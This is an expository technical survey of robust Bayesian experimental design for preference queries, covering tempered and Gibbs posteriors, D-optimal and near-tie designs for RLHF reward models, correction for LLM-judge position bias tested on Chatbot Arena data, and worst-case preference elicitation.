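It takes many answers to show that a model's predictions are inaccurate. A system that chooses questions one at a time relies on its model well before then, because it uses the model's estimates from earlier answers to choose each new question.

Such a system usually asks the question with the highest expected information gain. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that this method uses the likelihood twice, once to choose the question and once to learn from the answer. Suppose again that the weight w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and that β is 1. The best first question has a strength of about 2.5. The logit model predicts that the person will pick the worse option, B, 12% of the time. If they do, the probability of the larger weight drops from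 50% to 9%. But if people lapse 10% of the time, they pick B 16% of the time, and the probability should drop only to 22%. The system therefore underestimates how often people will pick B and infers too much when they do. It then chooses its next question as if the smaller weight were 91% likely.

In one example from Barlas and colleagues, the task is to find two hidden signal sources by measuring the signal at one place after another. When some measurements were corrupted, the ordinary method explored poorly and found neither source, while a method that relied less on its likelihood found both.

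### A worst case within a budget

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of question as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter first commits to a rule for choosing questions, which may be random. Nature then picks the true joint distribution q of weights and answers so that the answers reveal as little as possible about the weights. With no limit on q, nature would make the answers independent of the weights, and every question would be worthless. The paper therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the assumed distribution p to at most ρ, averaged over the questions the rule might select. Because the limit applies only to the average, nature can distort q heavily for the most informative questions and leave it unchanged for the others.

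The next step replaces the budget with a charge c per unit of divergence, so that for each question nature minimises

(information under q) + c · KL(q ‖ p).

A high charge corresponds to a small budget. Setting α = c/(1 + c), which lies between 0 and 1, gives the minimum as

I_α(x) = α/(α − 1) · log Σ_y [Σ_w p(w) p(y | w, x)^α]^(1/α).

This is *Sibson's alpha-mutual information*, which the paper calls the robust expected information gain. It approaches the ordinary expected information gain as α approaches 1, and falls to zero for every question as α approaches 0. For α just below 1, it is roughly the ordinary gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so it penalises questions whose answers vary a lot in how much information they give.

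The solution also shows how to update beliefs. Under the worst-case distribution, the probability of a weight after answer y is proportional to

p(w) p(y | w, x)^α.

This is a *tempered posterior*, a Bayesian update in which the likelihood is raised to a power below one, so that each answer counts for less. Other statisticians had proposed tempering as a remedy for wrong models. Here it follows from the same game that gives the criterion for choosing questions.

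In the example with two possible weights, let α be 0.5, which makes the penalty 1 per bit of distortion. For a question of strength 2.5, the logit model predicts that people pick the better option 97.7% of the time if w is 1.5 and 77.7% if w is 0.5. Nature moves these probabilities closer together, to 95.1% and 84.9%, which reduces the information in an answer from 0.076 bits to 0.022. The distortion is 0.020 bits, and adding it to the remaining information gives the robust gain of 0.042 bits.

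However, the robust criterion hardly changes the question. At α = 0.5, it raises the best strength from about 2.5 to about 2.6. If the main concern is that β is 3, the question should be about a third as strong, but the robust criterion makes it slightly stronger. The criterion protects against a general blurring of the answers, not against a particular rival model. A designer who can list the rival models can protect against them more directly with a maximin design over that list.

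With two weights and two answers, the criterion is a short sum. For larger problems, a computer has to estimate it from random samples, and the estimates are noisy and biased. Taking the question with the highest estimate may therefore select one that scored well only because of estimation error. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead optimises a probability distribution over designs, with a penalty for moving far from an initial distribution. In a linear regression with ten parameters, the criterion fell short of its best possible value by an average of 0.02 with this method, compared with 0.28 when taking the highest estimate, although the two methods also used different search algorithms.

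### Gains from the update and gains from the questions

The paper tests its method on two simulated problems, neither of which involves preference queries. In the first, the experimenter estimates the slope and intercept of a straight line and assumes normal errors, but the true errors have heavier tails. The second is an A/B test that divides 100 people between two variants to estimate each variant's success rate. The results vary more than the model allows because each variant's actual rate in an experiment differs at random from the rate the experimenter wants to know. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

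| α | Line, random settings | Line, optimal settings | A/B test, random split | A/B test, optimal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Random designs do not depend on α, so any improvement down those columns comes from the tempered update alone. For the line, tempering cuts the error by 32% with random settings but by only 4% with optimal ones. Choosing the settings well cuts the error far more, by 62% even with the ordinary criterion and update.

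In the A/B test, the optimal split is hardly better than a random split at α = 1, but its error is 21% lower at α = 0.115. Both the split and the update change between these two results, but a second comparison in the paper helps to separate their effects. With the ordinary criterion, 41 people see the first variant and the error is 0.106. The robust criterion at α = 0.147 assigns everyone to the second variant, and the error is 0.071. A rival criterion with the same tempered update assigns 39 people to the first variant, and the error is 0.076. The rival criterion therefore achieves about six sevenths of the improvement with almost the same split as the ordinary criterion.

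In both problems, the ordinary posterior's credible intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Tempering with lower values of α brought this frequency closer to the right level or made the intervals too wide.

The A/B test simulation draws the true rates from the experimenter's own prior, which favours tempering because a tempered update stays closer to that prior. Even so, the error rises again when α falls from 0.115 to 0.056. The paper describes α as a subjective choice made before seeing any data. It leaves open how to adjust α as answers arrive, and it leaves to later work how to plan a whole sequence of questions instead of only the next one.

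### The price of tempering

Suppose someone has to decide between two hypotheses using answers that are correct 90% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds by 9, so two agreeing answers give odds of 81 to 1. At α = 0.5, each answer multiplies the odds by only 3, so reaching 81 to 1 takes four agreeing answers. In general, a given nominal confidence requires 1/α times as many answers, or 18 times as many at the lowest α in the table.

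If the response model is right, tempering has no benefit, and four agreeing answers justify odds of 6,561 to 1. A system that tempers and keeps asking until it reaches a set level of confidence will then ask more questions than it needs to. Tempering may not hurt a system that asks a fixed number of questions and uses only the most probable weight, because with a flat prior it widens the posterior without moving its peak.

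Tempering can make the estimates worse when the prior is informative but wrong. Barlas and colleagues tested this on a straight line whose true coefficients were between 3 and 10 in size, while the prior was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. They measured the mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two agree. After ten measurements without outliers, the discrepancy was 0.13 for the ordinary method and 0.40 for their method with a tempering power of 0.4. When 30% of the measurements were outliers, the tempered method was again worse, at 0.69 compared with 0.55.

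Under a flat prior, tempering doesn't move the posterior's peak, so it doesn't remove bias. In the earlier example of an analyst who ignores lapses, the estimate stays at 0.81 when the true weight is 1. After 10,000 answers, the true weight is 15 standard deviations from the estimate without tempering and still 11 away at α = 0.5. α would have to be about 0.004 to bring the true weight within one standard deviation.

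Tempering also discounts every answer by the same power, but lapses make some answers much less trustworthy than others. The table shows the probability of the larger weight after one answer, given a prior probability of 50%.

| Question and answer | Ordinary update | Tempered, α = 0.5 | Update that allows for 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2.5, picks the better option | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| x = 2.5, picks the worse option | 9% | 24% | 22% |
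| x = 10, picks the worse option | 0.005% | 0.7% | 47% |

At a strength of 2.5, tempering gives nearly the right conclusion when the person picks the worse option, but it updates too little when they pick the better one. At a strength of 10, the tempered update still puts almost all the probability on a small weight, even though a lapse is by far the most likely explanation. Only an α of about 0.01 would correct this, and it would make every other answer count for almost nothing. A designer who suspects lapses does better to include them in the response model. Tempering is more useful for errors the designer can't specify.

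### Gibbs posteriors

Barlas and colleagues start from a more general update called a *Gibbs posterior*. It replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss function ℓ that measures how badly a weight fits an answer:

p(w) exp(−ω ℓ(w, x, y)).

The learning rate ω sets how much each answer counts. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, the result is the tempered posterior with α = ω. Other losses can treat suspicious observations differently from ordinary ones. The loss that did best in several of their experiments gives less weight to measurements far from what the model predicts. However, it requires the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the measurement, which doesn't exist when the measurement is a choice between A and B. Some other robust losses work for choices, but they have extra parameters that are hard to set.

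To select questions, Barlas and colleagues define the *Gibbs expected information gain*. For each possible answer, it takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior. It then averages these divergences, weighting each answer by

Σ_w p(w) exp(−ω ℓ(w, x, y)),

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The loss thus replaces the likelihood in both of its roles. *Gibbs Optimal Design of Experiments*, by Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, keeps the roles separate: the designer updates beliefs with a loss but predicts the data with a second, more flexible model. Barlas and colleagues object that designers often have no second model that they know to be close to the truth.

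The Gibbs criterion and Sibson's can choose very different questions even when they lead to the same tempered update. In the example with two possible weights, with ω and α both 0.5, Sibson's criterion selects a strength of about 2.6 and the Gibbs criterion about 4.8. This happens because tempering raises small probabilities relative to large ones. At a strength of 4.8, the logit model gives the worse option a probability of 4%, but the Gibbs criterion gives it a weight of 14%, which makes strong questions look more informative than they are. If people lapse 10% of the time, an answer at this strength provides 0.013 bits even to an analyst who knows the lapse rate, compared with 0.045 bits at a strength of 2.5. This example covers only one question and two possible weights, so it doesn't show that the Gibbs criterion generally does worse. Sibson's criterion also had a 4% to 13% lower error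 at every α below 1 in the A/B test that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* used to compare the two criteria.

### A test on preference queries

One of the four experiments by Barlas and colleagues involves preference queries. A simulated person compares two baskets with different amounts of three goods and marks the strength of preference on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's utility for a basket follows an economic formula with a weight for each good and a parameter for how easily one good can replace another. The system asks ten questions and then predicts the person's answers to other comparisons.

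Barlas and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the response model was correct. In the second, 40% of the answers were contaminated by subtracting between 0.5 and 1.5 and keeping the result within the scale, as if the person often favoured the second basket whatever it contained. In the third, the noise was four or ten times as large as the model assumed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predictions, averaged over 50 simulated runs, with ω = 0.6 for the tempered update.

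| How the system chose questions and updated | Model right | 40% contaminated | More noise than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain, ordinary update | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Ordinary gain, tempered update | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs gain, tempered update | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random questions, tempered update | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.026, so most of the differences in the first and last columns could be due to chance. With contaminated answers, the Gibbs method clearly beat the ordinary one. But random questions with the same tempered update did about as well, and Barlas and colleagues describe random selection as the main competitor in this problem. At ω = 0.8, random questions had a lower error than the Gibbs method in all three conditions.

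Tempering the update while still choosing questions by the ordinary gain helped little. With contaminated answers, the error was 0.189, much closer to the ordinary method's error than to the error with random questions. So the ordinary criterion seems to have picked poor questions in this problem, and there is little sign that the robust criterion picked better questions than random selection did. The comparison doesn't include random questions with an ordinary update, which would show how much tempering contributed.

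The robust choice also takes longer to compute. Ten questions took about two and a quarter hours on eight processor cores, or about 13 minutes per question, compared with an hour and twenty minutes in total when the questions were random. That is too long for a person to wait between questions, but it may be practical when the system can prepare questions for the next session overnight.

### Wrong priors and unrepresentative questions

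Tempering deals with a likelihood that may be wrong, but the prior can be wrong too. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Go and Isaac addressed this case in 2022 by letting the prior vary within a neighbourhood measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their criterion takes a cautious average over the parameter values, giving more influence to those under which the question would reveal little. In the example, a question of strength 2.5 is expected to yield 0.096 bits if w is 1.5 and 0.056 bits if w is 0.5. The plain average is 0.076, and the cautious average moves towards 0.056 as the designer trusts the prior less. The method does not protect against lapses or a wrong noise level, because it keeps the assumed probability of each answer given the weight.

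Choosing informative questions can also cause trouble of its own, because they may differ from the comparisons for which the system will later use the reward. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse this problem for models that predict a number. Let f* be the true relation, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ the relation fitted to the data. The mean squared prediction error is then

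E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)],

averaged over the cases that matter later. The first term is the error that the model cannot avoid, and the second comes from fitting it to limited data. The last term depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction. If the best approximation is 0.05 too high and the fitted one is another 0.03 higher, the squared error is 0.0064. If the fitted one is 0.03 lower instead, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is only 0.0004. Tang and colleagues call data that produce such cancellation *de-amplifying*.

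They also prove an upper limit on the prediction error, which grows in proportion to the largest ratio between how often a case occurs later and how often it occurs in the training data. If half of the later comparisons are weak but only 5% of the training questions are, this ratio is at least 10. A design that repeats a single question has no finite limit. The limit supports de-amplification less clearly, because it contains the product of the two errors, averaged over the training data, with the opposite sign. Cancellation on the training questions therefore loosens the limit.

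Tang and colleagues' criterion for choosing data adds terms for representativeness and de-amplification to the usual information term. They report that it did better in their experiments than criteria using only information, only representativeness, or both. Barlas and colleagues tested it on the straight line, where its discrepancy was lower than the ordinary method's when the assumed shape of the noise was wrong (0.14 against 0.16) but higher when there were outliers (0.72 against 0.55). They suggest that it fails to discard outliers because it relies on a separate sample of real data to choose each measurement. They did not include it in their preference experiment. Using it there would require a sample of the comparisons that the learned reward will later be used to decide, which a designer may not have at the start.

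Sloman and colleagues found in 2022 that, in some settings, prediction error depends both on how wrong the model is and on how unrepresentative the data are. They also found that this problem is smaller when the model includes more noise. Assuming more noise has much the same effect as tempering. For normally distributed measurements, tempering by α is identical to dividing the assumed variance by α. For choices, the match is only approximate. When a person picks the worse option at a strength of 10, halving β gives odds of 137 to 1 in favour of the smaller weight, and tempering by 0.5 gives 148 to 1. A designer can therefore get much of the effect of tempering by lowering β, which treats answers as noisier, without changing the rest of the method.

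## Optimal designs for language-model reward learning and the correction for judge bias

Developers of language models use preference queries on a large scale. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) reports that datasets usually contain between about 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, and that developers typically generate several responses to each prompt and pick two at random. Optimal design could make better use of people's answers, but most designs proposed for this purpose assume that the Bradley–Terry model, or a close relative, is true.

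### D-optimal designs for prompts and responses

Two designs from 2024 represent each response as a vector of d numbers, which a language model can provide, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pool of prompts with several responses each and asks people to rank all the responses to a prompt. It models their answers with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a person picks the top response with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks each later one in the same way from the responses that remain.

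The design gives each prompt i a probability π_i, and chooses these probabilities to maximise the determinant of

V = Σ_i π_i A_i A_iᵀ,

where each column of A_i is the feature difference between two responses to prompt i. Mukherjee and colleagues extend a classic theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that this D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance over the pool. It needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different prompts, so 55 are enough for ten weights even if the pool contains a million.

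They prove that when people score each response instead of ranking the responses, the largest squared prediction error falls roughly as d²/n after n questions. They obtain similar bounds for rankings. Uniform sampling cannot guarantee this rate. If only one of 1,000 prompts carries information about some feature, uniform sampling asks about that prompt only once in 1,000 questions, and the error bound grows with the size of the pool. In their experiments, the D-optimal designs put responses in the right order more often than the alternatives did.

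Scheid and colleagues use optimal design to choose pairs of responses under the Bradley–Terry model, before anyone labels them. They measure success by the simple regret, which is the largest gap over all prompts between the true reward of the best response and that of the response the learned reward ranks first. They prove an upper bound on this regret, and a lower bound showing that no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

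Both designs omit the factor σ(1 − σ), which amounts to the assumption of indifference described earlier. They may therefore select questions whose answers are almost certain in advance. Scheid and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that the response vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1. Rewards then differ by at most 2, so nobody prefers one response to another more than about 88% of the time.

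This limit is also an assumption about the noise level. In the one-weight example, suppose the strongest available question has x = 2. Always asking it is 96% efficient if β is 1. If β is 3, people choose the better option 99.8% of the time, the assumed limit no longer holds, and always asking that question is only 20% efficient.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use D-optimality to reduce the number of questions about trajectories. Their system first collects pairs of trajectories, without asking about them, until the determinant of the information they could provide has grown by a fixed factor. It then selects pairs greedily, each time adding the one that raises the determinant most. It stops early if the selected questions reach the determinant that asking about every pair once would have given. People can answer the whole batch in parallel, and the bound on regret grows only by a constant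 factor.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward of three variants and needed far fewer questions. The task's own reward function, rather than people, supplied the answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave richer response models, harder tasks and real feedback to future work, so the reduction in questions is little evidence of how the method performs when the response model is wrong.

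### Concentrating on near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality does not fit the purpose of a reward model. Predicting which of two responses is better requires only the sign of the reward difference. A confidence interval for the difference from 1 to 5 is enough to determine the sign, while a much narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is not. D-optimality accounts only for the uncertainty, not for how far the difference is from zero.

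Their criterion divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference, and chooses the design ξ that minimises the largest ratio:

max_x √(xᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ x) / |xᵀw|,

where x runs over the feature differences in the pool and M is the Fisher information matrix, this time with the factor σ(1 − σ). Since w is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose sign is settled from the list of those still to resolve, and designs the next questions for the rest. Finally it asks all the questions from these rounds again, because the proof requires that the final estimate use questions chosen independently of their answers. The proven version therefore pays for most of its questions twice.

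Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which selects the pair where half the width of the confidence interval exceeds the estimated reward difference by the most. They compare it with a rule that reduces only the uncertainty, in a case where each of d possible questions measures a different weight. One weight has a small value ε and the rest are 1. The uncertainty rule needs on the order of d/ε² questions, because it measures every weight as precisely as the smallest one requires. The simpler rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, though they leave out constants and logarithms.

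Under the assumed model, the round-based algorithm orders every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. The main term in its bound on the number of labels exceeds a lower limit for any method by a factor that depends on how consistent people are. This factor is at most 1.2 if no reward difference exceeds 2, and at most 19 if differences can reach 5. Zhao and Jun also report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference data and synthetic data. Their method can use other response models, such as the probit, but the designer has to know which one is right.

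A wrong response model can reverse the sign of a comparison. In the earlier example, ignoring lapses led an analyst to estimate two weights of 1 as 0.89 and 0.29. Suppose one response has an extra unit of the first feature and the other has two extra units of the second. The second response is better by 1, but the fitted reward is 0.31 higher for the first. Using near ties may reduce this problem, because a given lapse rate then shrinks all reward differences by about the same factor, which preserves their signs. The guarantees in these four papers do not cover this kind of error.

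### Bradley–Terry scores as a projection

If people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it still produces a reward. With many answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the weights that minimise

Σ_i s_i KL(p_i ‖ σ(x_iᵀw)),

where s_i is the share of questions of type i, p_i is the true probability of choosing the first option, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to separate models. Statisticians call this closest fit a *projection* of the truth onto the model. The shares s_i appear in the formula, so when the model is wrong, the design affects the value of the estimate as well as its precision.

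Suppose that people prefer system A to system B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If a design compares all three pairs equally often, the three systems get equal Bradley–Terry scores. If it leaves out the comparison between C and A, the scores rank A above B and B above C, and predict that people prefer A to C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Collecting more answers to the same questions will not correct this error.

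*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry scores as a projection when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, and derives an A-optimal rule for choosing comparisons. An *A-optimal* design minimises the sum of the variances of the estimates, which is the trace of the inverse information matrix. Two uncorrelated estimates with variances of 1 and 4 are as good under D-optimality as two with variances of 2 each, because both products are 4. The second pair is better under A-optimality, because its variances add up to 4 instead of 5.

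An analyst can keep the design from changing what the scores mean by choosing a target mix of comparisons and weighting the answers to match it. Suppose the target mix is even, but only 10% of the questions compare C with A, while the other two pairs get 45% each. Each answer about C and A should then count 4.5 times as much as each of the others. This makes the scores equal again on average, but noisier, because a tenth of the answers carries a third of the weight.

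### Judge bias as a nuisance parameter

Developers also save money by asking a language model, called an *LLM judge*, which response is better. Judges can have biases that people lack, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that correcting a judge using a sample of human answers may not be enough, because the design then selects a different mix of questions, in which errors that cancelled out in the sample may no longer do so.

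One of their simulations has a single feature and questions of strength 3, 2 and −1, where a negative strength means the second response has more of the feature. People don't care about the feature, so its true weight is 0, but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time whatever the question. If 10% of the questions have strength 3, 20% have strength 2 and 70% have strength −1, the average strength is zero. The judge's bias then favours the feature in 30% of the questions and counts against it in the other 70%, but the 30% are stronger, so the two effects cancel and an analyst who ignores the bias still estimates a weight of 0. If the three strengths are equally common, the same analyst estimates a weight of 0.12.

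Du and colleagues build the suspected bias into the response model. People follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the judge picks the first response with probability

σ(xᵀθ + Wᵀa).

Here θ is the vector of human reward weights, W describes the features of a question that might sway the judge, and a measures how strongly they do so. The bias a is a nuisance parameter. For a bias towards the first response, W is 1 for every question.

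The Fisher information for θ and a together has three distinct blocks. A is the information about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias if the reward were known, and C measures the overlap between them. The information about the reward that remains after estimating the bias is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A question that changes the reward and bias terms in the same way adds to A, but the subtraction can remove most of what it adds. With one reward weight and one bias parameter, the subtraction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the information, where ρ² = C²/(AD). If ρ is 0.7, 51% is left, so the designer needs about twice as many labels as a calculation using only A would give. The same calculation, with the subtraction included, gives the earlier design that put 27% of its questions at x = 10 to learn the weight when the lapse rate was unknown.

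Du and colleagues call their method *Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design*. It minimises

½ tr(G (A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ)⁻¹),

where tr is the trace and G gives more importance to errors that would change which responses the trained language model writes. This is a weighted form of A-optimality. They prove that, for large samples and a correct model, no estimator can have a lower worst-case regret than this formula gives for a design, and they construct an estimator that reaches the limit.

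The table compares three designs in the simulation with strengths 3, 2 and −1. The analyst has one human label for every judge label, and each design must use each strength for at least 5% of its questions. All three use the same estimator, which allows for the bias. The last column gives the average regret over 6,000 simulated datasets, multiplied by the number of judge labels (15,360).

| Design | Shares at strengths 3, 2 and −1 | Information if the bias were known | Information after adjustment | Scaled regret |
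|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bias when choosing | 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.25 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Even split | 33% each | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted for the bias | 46%, 5%, 49% | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.43 |

The design that ignores the bias mostly uses the strongest question and almost always puts the response with more of the feature first. A judge who picks that response might value the feature or just favour the first position, so ρ² is 0.81 and four fifths of the apparent information is lost once the bias is accounted for. The adjusted design puts this response second in about half of the questions. It has considerably less apparent information, but 83% of it is left after accounting for the bias. The design that ignores the bias would need about 2.7 times as many labels to match it.

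Sometimes the adjustment makes almost no difference. In another simulation, Du and colleagues drew 600 candidate questions with two features, where positive and negative feature differences were equally likely. The judge again had a constant bias towards the first response. The adjusted design had less than 1% lower regret than the design that ignored the bias, while random selection had 36% to 54% more. Such a pool already balances the order of the responses, so most sensible designs can separate the effect of position from reward.

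### Too few or too many bias terms

The adjustment protects only against biases that W can represent. To test this, Du and colleagues kept the judge's constant bias but changed the model that the designer and the analyst used. With the correct model and 3,840 judge labels, the scaled regret was 0.70. When they left the bias out of the model, it rose to 27.6, by far the highest of all the models, although the value predicted from the design criterion was the lowest, at 0.39. Since more labels reduce only the variance, the gap between predicted and actual scaled regret would widen with a larger sample.

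Adding one unnecessary bias term raised the scaled regret only slightly, to 0.76, but allowing a separate bias for each of the six types of question raised it to 4.0. A bias that can take any form can explain every answer the judge gives, so only the human labels provide information about human preferences. Including an unnecessary term is therefore safer than omitting a necessary one, but the designer still has to rule out most of the biases a judge might have.

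These simulations test a wrong response model only for the judge. The simulated people always follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the correction would not account for lapses or regret in human choices.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Du and colleagues also tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Their archive has 49,635 usable comparisons with verdicts from 17 LLM judges. They combined five budgets of human labels, from 32 to 512, with three budgets of judge labels, from 256 to 1,024, and split the data at random 15 times for each of the 15 combinations.

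The true human reward is unknown, so they fitted a reference reward to a separate set of human answers and measured *proxy regret*, the regret relative to this reference. The table gives averages over all judges, budgets and splits. "Unadjusted" is their design without the correction for bias. Cross-entropy measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit new human answers, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

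| Choice of questions | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Cross-entropy on new human answers | Accuracy on new human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting estimate) | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only, no judge | 18.25 | 0.6829 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain answers | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Unadjusted | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
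| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

The adjustment cut proxy regret by 29% relative to the unadjusted design, and average regret was lower in 14 of the 15 splits. Relative to D-optimality, it cut proxy regret by 19%, and average regret was lower in 12 of the 15 splits. The second comparison matters more for choosing a method, since D-optimality is simpler and already did better than the unadjusted design. If proxy regret were inversely proportional to the number of labels, a D-optimal design would need about 23% more labels to match the adjusted one, but Du and colleagues did not measure the saving in labels directly.

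The adjusted design's advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 32 human and 256 judge labels, its proxy regret was half that of the unadjusted design. With 128 human and 1,024 judge labels, it was only 15% lower. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human labels, D-optimality did slightly better than the adjusted design, though the differences were within chance variation.

Accuracy on new human answers hardly changed. Out of 10,000 comparisons, the adjusted design would predict about eight more correctly than the D-optimal design and five more than random selection, though the difference from random selection could be due to chance. Du and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%, so probabilities can improve without raising accuracy. But the gain in cross-entropy over the D-optimal design was also small, at 0.0004. All the fitted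 rewards predict these answers only a little better than a coin toss, which limits how much advantage any design can show.

Proxy regret shows a much larger difference partly because it compares each fitted reward with another fitted reward. This reference reward comes from the same data that Du and colleagues used to construct the features and describe the judges' biases. A low proxy regret therefore shows that a design recovered the reference reward from few labels, but the reference reward may miss much of what people prefer.

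The low score for human labels alone also looks odd, since adding real human answers made the starting estimate worse. This is probably because the final update does not reuse the 128 comparisons behind the starting estimate and has no penalty on large weights, so a few dozen human labels give a very noisy result. Some of the differences between designs might be smaller with a more stable estimator.

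The benefit also varied between judges. ρ² averaged 0.70 under the unadjusted design, which leaves 30% of the information in the direction where reward and bias overlap most, and 0.29 under the adjusted design. The three judges with the largest gains all had a ρ² above 0.95. The four judges with 70 billion parameters or more had a ρ² between 0.46 and 0.61, and none had a gain clearly different from zero. All 17 judges are open models from 2023 and 2024, so the test does not show how much the correction would help with the stronger judges now available.

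### When the adjustment makes the design worse

In practice, developers have to learn W from earlier questions that both people and the judge have answered. If n is the number of new judge labels and m the number of earlier comparisons, Du and colleagues show that the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + K/m.

Φ is the value the design criterion would have if W were exactly right. K, which also depends on the design, measures how much errors in W affect the estimated reward. An adjusted design can have a smaller Φ but a larger K. When m is small, the term containing K dominates and the ranking of the designs reverses.

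The example with strengths 3, 2 and −1 shows why this can happen. The adjusted design relies on the contrast between questions at 3 and questions at −1, so any part of that contrast the bias model doesn't capture is counted as reward. If the learned W makes the judge's bias 0.2 too low, in log-odds, at strength 3 and 0.2 too high at strength −1, the estimated weight shifts by about 0.08 under the adjusted design but only 0.045 under the unadjusted one. The unadjusted design is less sensitive to errors in the bias model because it gets so little information about the reward from the judge that its estimate depends more on the human labels.

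Du and colleagues tested the reversal with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, and varied the number of earlier comparisons used to learn W. The table shows the adjusted design's scaled regret minus the unadjusted design's, so negative values mean the adjustment reduced regret.

| Earlier comparisons | Difference in scaled regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 | 1.12 to 2.05 |
| 480 | +0.77 | 0.38 to 1.17 |
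| 960 | −0.04 | −0.24 to 0.16 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 | −0.54 to −0.35 |

With a perfect description of the bias, the difference would be about −0.71. The adjustment needed at least as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels to break even, and twice as many to gain a clear advantage. These thresholds apply only to this simulation, but they help in interpreting the Chatbot Arena test. That test used 8,575 earlier comparisons with human answers, 8 to 33 times the number of new judge labels, and its budgets excluded them. A project with that many human answers probably has enough to use the adjustment. One with only a few hundred may do better with a D-optimal design, or may have to use its first human labels to learn how the judge is biased.

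## Worst-case elicitation and fitted noise levels in reward learning

Du and colleagues corrected for a judge's bias by estimating extra parameters in the response model. Preference learning also has two older ways of dealing with unreliable answers. One uses no answer probabilities and guards against the worst reward consistent with the answers. The other keeps the Bradley–Terry model but fits the noise level instead of assuming it is 1.

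### Worst-case elicitation

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, want to recommend one item from a list after asking about ten questions. Their main example is a Los Angeles agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. Each item v is a list of feature values, and its reward, which they call utility, is wᵀv. Before the first question, the weights w can lie anywhere in a bounded region, such as the set of all non-negative weights that add up to 1.

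Each answer cuts this region. If people never made errors, a choice of A over B would leave only the weights under which A is at least as good as B. To allow for errors, the method lets A be worse than B by some amount ε_k in question k:

wᵀ(v_A − v_B) ≥ −ε_k, with ε_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k ε_k ≤ Γ.

Γ limits how inconsistent a person's answers can be overall. The person may make one large error or several small ones, as long as their total size stays within Γ. The method treats all the remaining weights as possible and none as more probable than another.

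The system then recommends an item by one of two rules. *Max-min utility* picks the item whose lowest possible utility is highest. *Min-max regret* picks the item whose largest possible shortfall from the best item is smallest.

Suppose there are two features whose weights add up to 1. Item A scores 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, item B the reverse, and item C scores 0.45 on both. Before any answers, A and B could each be worth nothing, so C is the safest choice. If a person prefers A to B and makes no errors, the first weight is at least 0.5, and both max-min utility and min-max regret recommend A. With Γ = 0.2, the same answer implies only that the first weight is at least 0.4. Max-min utility now recommends C, because C is certain to be worth 0.45 and A might be worth only 0.4. Min-max regret still recommends A, which is at most 0.2 worse than the best item, while C could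 be 0.55 worse.

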